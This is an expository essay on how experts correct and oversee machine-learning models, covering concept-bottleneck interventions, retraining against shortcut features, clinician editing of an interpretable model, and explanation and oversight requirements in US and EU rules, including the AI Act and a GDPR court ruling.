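A photograph has no column for asthma that an expert could edit. Concept bottleneck models are networks that work in two stages to get round this. The first stage estimates whether an image shows certain named concepts, such as dots on the skin, and the second predicts the answer from those estimates. If the network detects dots on unmarked skin, a dermatologist can change the value to "absent" and the second stage will recalculate the diagnosis. This corrects one case and leaves the network as it was. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) defines the benefit as

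P( h(corrected concepts) = f(x) ) − P( h(detected concepts) = f(x) ),

where h is the second stage and f(x) the true answer.

Researchers often simulate the expert by inserting the true concept values from the dataset, as *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) does. Simulated corrections can work well. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), strengthening the concepts labelled as present raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 81.7 to 87.1 per cent. It fixed 41 per cent of the errors and changed 2.7 per cent of the right answers. On photographs of birds, it fixed 61 per cent of the errors but changed 10 per cent of the right answers.

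Real people have had less success. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that experts' corrections mostly lowered the model's accuracy, even though the corrected concept values were at least as accurate as before. Lay people's corrections also lowered the accuracy of a good model, but generally improved a poor one. The paper concludes that the models were mostly not aligned with the concepts people were adjusting.

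One possible reason is leakage, where a concept's value also carries information about something else. An estimate of 0.7 for dots instead of 0.6 might give the second stage information about the diagnosis that has nothing to do with dots. An expert who replaces 0.7 with 1 corrects the value for dots but also removes that information. Networks that allow only yes or no for each concept leak less, but according to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, they start out less accurate and improve slowly when people correct only a few concepts.

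People also leave many wrong concepts uncorrected. The estimates in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) imply that a typical participant made a correction in only about 12 per cent of the trials with wrong concepts, or about 35 per cent if participants who did not use the correction feature are left out. Participants did choose their corrections sensibly, since the odds that they changed a concept were about five times as high when the model had detected the concepts wrongly as when it had done so correctly.

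Experts can also edit named factors in a language model's decisions. In *IDEA* (2026), three domain experts examined 100 cases that a system had got wrong, removed factors they considered irrelevant and added missing ones. Their edits fixed 38 cases. A language model that reasoned step by step got 12 of the same cases right when given equivalent advice in words. This suggests that editing a factor changes a decision more reliably than describing the change.

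But the experiment included only errors, so it cannot show how many right answers the same edits would have made wrong. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, fixing 38 per cent of its errors corrects 7.6 cases. Making 9.5 per cent of its right answers wrong would cancel that gain.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

Experts can also mark the parts of an input that a network should ignore, and engineers can then retrain the network with a penalty for using them. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tried this on a plant disease in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They took colour photographs of discs cut from sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. They also took hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light. A network trained on the hyperspectral images distinguished healthy from infected leaves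 with 99 per cent accuracy.

This seemed too good for such a difficult task. Heat maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the nutrient jelly under the leaf discs, which reflected light differently in healthy and infected samples. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason, and the team retrained the network to minimise

Σₙ Σₖ −cₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂hₙⱼ Σₖ cₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

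The first term penalises wrong answers. For image n and class k, yₙₖ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class, and cₖ is a weight that compensates for unequal class sizes. The second term penalises wrong reasons. hₙⱼ is the activity at position j in one of the network's last layers, and Aₙⱼ is 1 where the expert has marked the image as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much a small change at that position would alter the output, so this term penalises only sensitivity to marked positions. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. Engineers choose λ₁ and λ₂ to set the strength of each penalty.

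Schramowski and colleagues checked the correction by replacing the background in the test images. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for healthy and infected leaves, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Background of the test images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

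The retrained network was slightly less accurate on the original images and much more accurate on images where the jelly gave no clue to the right answer. New heat maps showed it using only the leaf, often the disease spots themselves. But it still lost 8 to 13 points, whereas a network that ignored the background would have scored the same in all three rows. The artificial backgrounds may have disrupted it in other ways. It may also still be using the jelly in ways the heat maps don't show, because the penalty applies to a late layer, where a position over the leaf can also contain information from the jelly beside it.

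The correction failed on a second network, trained on the ordinary colour photographs. No setting the team tried made the network ignore the background completely, probably because those images contain less information about the leaf itself. An expert can rule out a shortcut, but the data must contain something else the network can learn from. The biologist also contributed little to the correction, since she supplied a single rule for all the images and the researchers simulated the rest of the interaction.

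### Removing patterns that may be true

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, had clinicians inspect an entire model before testing it. The model, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) trained on 15,589 intensive care stays in Münster, predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed its 85 terms in four hours. They found problems in 33 and removed 18.

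Five of those were curves for a blood-clotting test. The team noticed that the hospital had changed its procedure for the test, so the old pattern would not apply to new patients. That was a sound reason to remove them, but the team removed ten other terms mainly because it could not interpret them, and a pattern can be real even if no one understands it. The team also tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that other clinicians would have chosen differently.

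The next table shows the effect on accuracy. The precision-recall score suits rare outcomes, and random guessing would score about 0.06.

| Version of the model | Precision-recall score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 80 terms for single inputs | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The same with five terms for pairs | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| After the clinicians removed 18 terms | 0.119 | 0.680 |

Hegselmann and colleagues say that the inspection improved performance. The final model did perform better than the 85-term model, but the five pair terms had made that model worse, and the clinicians removed all five. The final model performed no better than the model with only the 80 single terms, and possibly slightly worse. The differences are small enough to be chance, so removing the other 13 terms had no clear benefit or harm. Some removals may also have had little effect because related terms remained. For instance, the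 clinicians removed a curve for how much a measure of blood acidity varied over three days but kept the one for its variation over one day.

Experts who understand a pattern in a model can still disagree about whether to change it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower score than those with a little, and five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debts may have no experience of repaying one. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One argued that other inputs already covered inexperience, and the other did not want to penalize people for having no debt. The second reason is a judgement about fairness, so testing the model's accuracy could not show whether it is right.

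An edit can also make a model fit the user's beliefs better but the data worse. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) asked 43 people from a university, most of them students without special knowledge, to work with models of income, house prices and heart disease. The researchers split each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the model on one part, and gave participants rules drawn from the other. Some participants could only read the model's rules, some could rewrite them, and some could rewrite them with automatic suggestions.

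| What participants could do | Accuracy on the model's own data | Accuracy on the data behind the participants' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Rewrite | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Rewrite with suggestions | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Rewriting lowered the score on the model's own data by 19 points. The gains in the last column varied between tasks and were not significant overall. Whether the edits improved the model depends on which part of the data resembles the people it will be used on. Similarly, when a doctor disagrees with a model, either her patients or her beliefs may be unusual.

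People who could rewrite the rules also became much better at predicting the model's output. On the heart disease task, they were right 89 per cent of the time without seeing the rules, compared with 61 per cent for those who had only read them. In Kayande's framework, they had narrowed Gap 1 by bringing the model closer to their own thinking, so their scores do not show that they understood the original model.

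### Feedback that changes only the user

One participant who had rewritten the rules said, "It's like the AI 'thinks' how I do." People may take a model's agreement with them as a sign that it has improved. They can also believe a model has changed when it hasn't.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, tested how giving feedback affects users' views of a system. Their systems stayed 80 per cent accurate throughout and did not learn from the feedback. In the first experiment, 107 online workers reviewed a system that found faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. On average, participants thought the system became less accurate, and those who redrew boxes judged the change more harshly. According to the abstract,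 giving feedback lowered trust, but the difference in this experiment was not statistically significant.

Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 computing students, used a system that classified passages from textbooks. This time participants thought the system became more accurate, whether or not they had given it feedback. Giving feedback therefore does not reliably raise or lower people's opinion of a model. Their impression of whether it has improved is also an unreliable check, since they thought accuracy fell in the earlier task and rose in this one, when it had stayed the same in both.

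The corrections people make may still be good. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 713 online participants corrected the boxes that a fictitious classifier had drawn around blurred faces. Their corrections were generally satisfactory, and it made little difference whether the classifier's mistakes came early or late. But recognising a face takes no expertise, so the result is weak evidence about experts who have to decide which parts of a scan are irrelevant.

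### Explanations or errors alone

In error analysis, a team looks for what a model's mistakes have in common, then corrects labels or collects more cases of that kind, without needing to know how the model works. The people who only filed hockey and baseball messages were doing a simple version of this, and with enough examples and all the words they built the best classifiers. But they never did better than the people with explanations when both groups took the same number of actions. Error analysis therefore seems better when examples are easy to get, while explanations seem more useful when examples are scarce, as with a rare disease.

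The experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed, because the people who saw them could also edit words. An editable list of words might have worked just as well without explanations of individual predictions.

Error analysis is weakest when a fault causes no errors in the available data. The plant network was right 99 per cent of the time, and its few mistakes would probably not have shown anyone that it was relying on the jelly in the background. Heat maps showed this, although a test with replaced backgrounds would also have done so if somebody had thought to run one.

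A team that suspects the cause of a model's errors may be able to fix them without explanations. Schramowski and colleagues also added copies of the training images with the suspect part randomized and the label unchanged. They used pictures of clothes with a misleading patch in one corner, and a simulated user who always identified the patch. One copy per image raised accuracy on new pictures from 48 to 82 per cent, and three copies raised it to 85 per cent, the same as the penalty method.

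An error analysis of the hospital's records would have supported the pneumonia model's asthma term, so somebody had to read the term and recognise it as a mistake. It is still unclear how often experts can do this for faults that nobody has already pointed out. A good trial would give all the experts the same editing tools and the same list of errors, show explanations to half of them, and then count how many errors their edits fix and how many correct predictions they spoil, both measured on new patients.

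## Whether oversight needs explanations, tests or both

Overseeing a model means checking how it behaves and correcting, overruling or stopping it when necessary. What an overseer needs to know depends on the job. A hospital that buys a model is answerable for all of its patients, and the committee that approves the model needs to know how often it makes mistakes, on which patients, and how much harm they do. A doctor who uses the model is answerable for her own patients, and if she supervises its daily output she has to recognise mistakes as they happen (zᴴ in Chen and colleagues' notation). Someone whose loan application a model rejected needs enough information to argue that the decision is wrong.

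People overseeing a model don't strictly have to be able to predict its output, though it may help. They do need the authority to get someone to act on the faults they find. American and European rules differ on who should understand a model, and they rarely require anyone to check whether those people do.

### Software whose basis a doctor can review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device, so a company may need clearance before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some programs that advise health professionals. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four conditions for this exemption. The program must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results. It must support a professional's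 decision without directing it. It must also enable the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Software that reads X-rays, mammograms or photographs of moles therefore remains a device, however good its explanations are. A model that works from a table of facts about the patient could qualify, but not for urgent decisions, because the FDA thinks a professional would have too little time to review the basis. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the program predicted an event within 24 hours. The National Law Review notes that many health care contexts could count as time-critical.

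The FDA recommends that developers explain the "basis" by describing in plain language the program's purpose, its inputs, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, including any patient groups in which it has not been tested. The FDA does not ask for the model's full calculation, and a developer can describe the method as generally as "statistical modeling". The program should also flag missing or unexpected data for each patient. Most of this is the kind of evidence of reliability that Durán and Jongsma want. The FDA adds that it helps professionals to see how the program applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching her data to a treatment guideline. This is easy to show for software that follows a guideline but hard for a neural network.

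The exemption's weakness is that it depends on what the software is intended to enable, not on what doctors do with it. The FDA says only that "in some cases" developers may need to test usability. Software that meets the conditions no longer counts as a device, so the FDA's oversight of devices doesn't cover it. The exemption therefore relies on doctors to do some of the checking, and assumes that those who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so and notice mistakes. The *JAMA* trial gives reason to doubt this, since many clinicians accepted a diagnosis of pneumonia from a heat map that highlighted bones. The FDA recognises automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, and says that urgency makes it worse. But time can also be short in routine work, as it was for the breast radiologists who had less than three minutes per patient.

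### Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III lists some of these by use, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Others, including many medical devices, are products or safety components of products that already need an independent safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I.

Article 13 covers what the maker must tell the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where applicable, they must also describe features that help explain its output, but the article does not prescribe a type of explanation. A maker could probably comply with an opaque model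 and thorough test results.

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the maker to enable the people who oversee the system in use to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. This fits Páez's view fairly well, because overseers need to know where the system fails but do not have to follow its calculations. They also have the difficult job of catching problems that the tests missed, because Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that persist after the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness, have been applied (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025).

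For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each catches half of the false matches and they err independently, together they miss a quarter, but if both mistake the same lookalikes for matches, they still miss half. The rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where it is disproportionate under the law.

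Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and if one unit was sold before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same model. A private hospital could therefore buy an X-ray model in 2031 that neither article covers. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

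The same regulation weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now support staff in learning about AI, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of knowledge.

Under Article 86, in the European Commission's text, someone seriously affected by a decision based on a system in Annex III can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right is closest to Miller's view, because the explanation has to suit the person who asks for it. The explanation also concerns the decision more than the model. A bank might comply by telling an applicant that a loan officer used a credit score and refused her mainly because of her income, without explaining how the model calculated the score.

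The right to an explanation in Article 86 is outside the part of the Act that lawmakers postponed, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force (2026)* that the changes leave other dates alone. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone could enforce the right before then.

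### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions that a computer makes alone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. It also gave her a score that showed her credit was very good.

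A court in Vienna appointed an expert to say what information the agency had to give the woman. The expert's list included the facts the agency had used, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. So that she could check these, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers. This is close to Rudin's standard, because she could have used this information to redo the calculation.

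The Court of Justice set a different standard. She was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. If the real assessment differed from the score it had sent her, it also had to explain the difference.

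The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. But a short explanation does not let the woman check whether it is faithful, as the expert's list would have done. If the agency claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access in such cases. This arrangement is sensible because the woman receives an explanation she can use and someone with access to the details can check whether it is true, but it works only if the court or authority has the skill to do so.

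### Independent challenge inside a bank

American bank regulators focus more on the people who review a model before and during its use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends "effective challenge", critical analysis by experts who know enough to judge the model, are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

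The reviewers examine the model's design, including its assumptions and the choice of data. They also compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. When evaluating the theory behind a model is impractical, the Federal Reserve suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others. A bank could therefore study an opaque credit model with SHAP scores, or run it beside an additive model and investigate the applicants the two models score differently. If a vendor refuses to reveal its code, the bank should still learn about the model's design, data and performance, and check the results itself.

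This approach combines the demand for tested reliability with some of Rudin's concern for how a model works. A reviewer who only compared the model's predictions with outcomes would have approved the asthma rule.

The guidance has little force, though. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if the bank manages its models so poorly that unsafe practices result. The guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call new and rapidly changing. Banks have to work out their own controls for these systems, even though reviewers probably find them the hardest to understand.

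### Who has to understand, and who checks

| Rule | Who has to understand | Proof that they do |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for clinical software | The health professional who uses it | Usability tests in some cases |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation that uses the system | None specified |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | None specified, though the system must allow effective oversight |
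| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by the decision | None, though the explanation must be clear |
| GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it | The person affected by the decision | None, though a court can judge the explanation |
| US bank guidance | Independent reviewers, and users as far as the model's limits are concerned | Expertise, but no test of what they have understood |

The rules mostly regulate what information people receive, and the experiments give little reason to assume that people who receive it will understand the system. People tend to overrate their own understanding, so an overseer's signed statement that she understands the system is weak evidence that she does. A general reminder about automation bias may also be less effective than the warning about one unusual flat in the New York experiment.

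A hospital could test an overseer directly without much difficulty, by mixing cases the model got wrong with cases it got right and recording which outputs she rejects. If she recognised 15 of 20 errors, like Expert B in the invented example, her true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from 53 to 89 per cent, but the hospital would at least know that she catches some errors. It would also have to count the correct outputs she rejects. A regulator who took the phrase "effectively overseen" in Article 14 seriously could ask for results like these.

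### A hospital approves a diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital is considering a neural network that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The company supplies accuracy figures from other hospitals and a heat map for each image. The reviewers are a radiologist, a data scientist and the manager responsible for patient safety.

| What the reviewers want to know | Could explanations show it? | Could tests show it? |
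|---|---|---|
| What might the network use besides the lungs? | They could suggest something to investigate | Yes, once somebody suspects a particular feature |
| How many cases of pneumonia will it miss here? | No | Yes, on the hospital's own X-rays |
| Is it less accurate for some groups of patients? | No | Yes, if the groups are large enough |
| Do the hospital's doctors notice its mistakes? | No | Yes, by including wrong advice |
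| Did patients whom nobody followed up have pneumonia? | No | No |
| Will it work with a scanner the hospital has yet to buy? | No | Not until the scanner arrives |
| How many false alarms are acceptable for each extra case found? | No | No |

The data scientist runs the network on 1,000 old X-rays, and it detects 90 of the 100 confirmed pneumonia cases among them. With so few cases, its true detection rate for patients like these could be from about 83 to 94 per cent. It detects all 30 cases X-rayed with a portable machine, but only 60 of the other 70. Several heat maps highlight a mark at the edge of the image, which the radiologist recognises as the portable machine's label.

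The data scientist covers the label and runs the network again. It now finds only 21 of the 30. Covering a blank patch of the same size changes nothing, so the covering itself does not cause the loss. Without the label, the network would have found 81 of the 100 cases. The reviewers needed the heat maps or a lucky guess to suspect the label, a radiologist who knew what it was, and the test to learn that nine correct answers depended on it.

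If the model were readable, the reviewers could also look through its terms for a fault like the asthma rule.

Heat maps are useful to reviewers, but seeing one with every X-ray may not help doctors make better decisions. The hospital can test this by showing some doctors the network's output alone and others the output with a heat map, and by including cases where the network is wrong. If the maps make no difference to the doctors' decisions, the hospital can leave them off the doctors' screens and keep them for reviewers and for investigating mistakes.

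Tests cannot settle how to weigh false alarms against missed cases. The safety manager may accept ten false alarms to find one more case of pneumonia, while the radiologist, who has to deal with the alarms, may not. They also have to decide who can switch the network off, and who will be responsible if a doctor follows its advice and a patient dies.

### The appearance of accountability

Martens and colleagues warn that explanations may create "an illusion of accountability" and leave the true reasons for decisions without proper scrutiny. The danger is greater when the law requires explanations, because an organisation can then show that it has produced them. A hospital might keep a heat map for every X-ray although nobody has checked the maps against the network, and an inspector who finds the files complete may look no further. If a patient is harmed, the company can argue that the doctor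 had everything she needed to notice the mistake. She would then take the blame for an error that, on the evidence from trials, many of her colleagues would also have missed.

The Austrian case shows how this can happen. Before the courts intervened, the credit agency could point to an explanation that included a score and a statement about weights. But the score suggested that the woman had very good credit, even though the phone company had just turned her down because her credit wasn't good enough.

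Defenders of required explanations can use the same case. The woman could challenge the agency because the law gave her a right to reasons, and the reasons she received did not fit the decision. The Court of Justice argued that people who cannot understand the reasons for an automated decision cannot fully use their right to contest it. Accuracy figures would not have helped her, because even if a model is right about 95 per cent of applicants, the other 5 per cent still need a way to show that it was wrong about them. The mistake may also be in the data. If a clerk typed £26,000 instead of £36,000, an applicant who learns that her income was decisive will know to check that figure.

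A person can appeal a decision without an explanation by asking for a human to review the case, a right the GDPR also gives her. But she would not know which documents to bring, and the official might just repeat the computer's decision. The argument for explanations is therefore convincing for people who want to contest a decision about themselves. It is much weaker for doctors and other overseers, who usually have the case in front of them and can form their own opinion.

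Even for applicants, a true explanation of one refusal is not enough to contest discrimination, which only a comparison of many decisions can reveal.

Patients have less protection than borrowers under these European rules. Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage but not ordinary diagnostic devices. The GDPR right applies to decisions a computer makes alone. A patient whose doctor followed a wrong output would generally have to rely on medical law to find out why.

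Regulators could check explanations as well as require them, which would make a false appearance of accountability harder to maintain. For example, an inspector could take 200 refusal letters from a bank, change each application as its letter describes, and run the model again. If the letters are accurate, all 200 applications should now succeed. The inspector would need access to the model but would not have to understand how it works.
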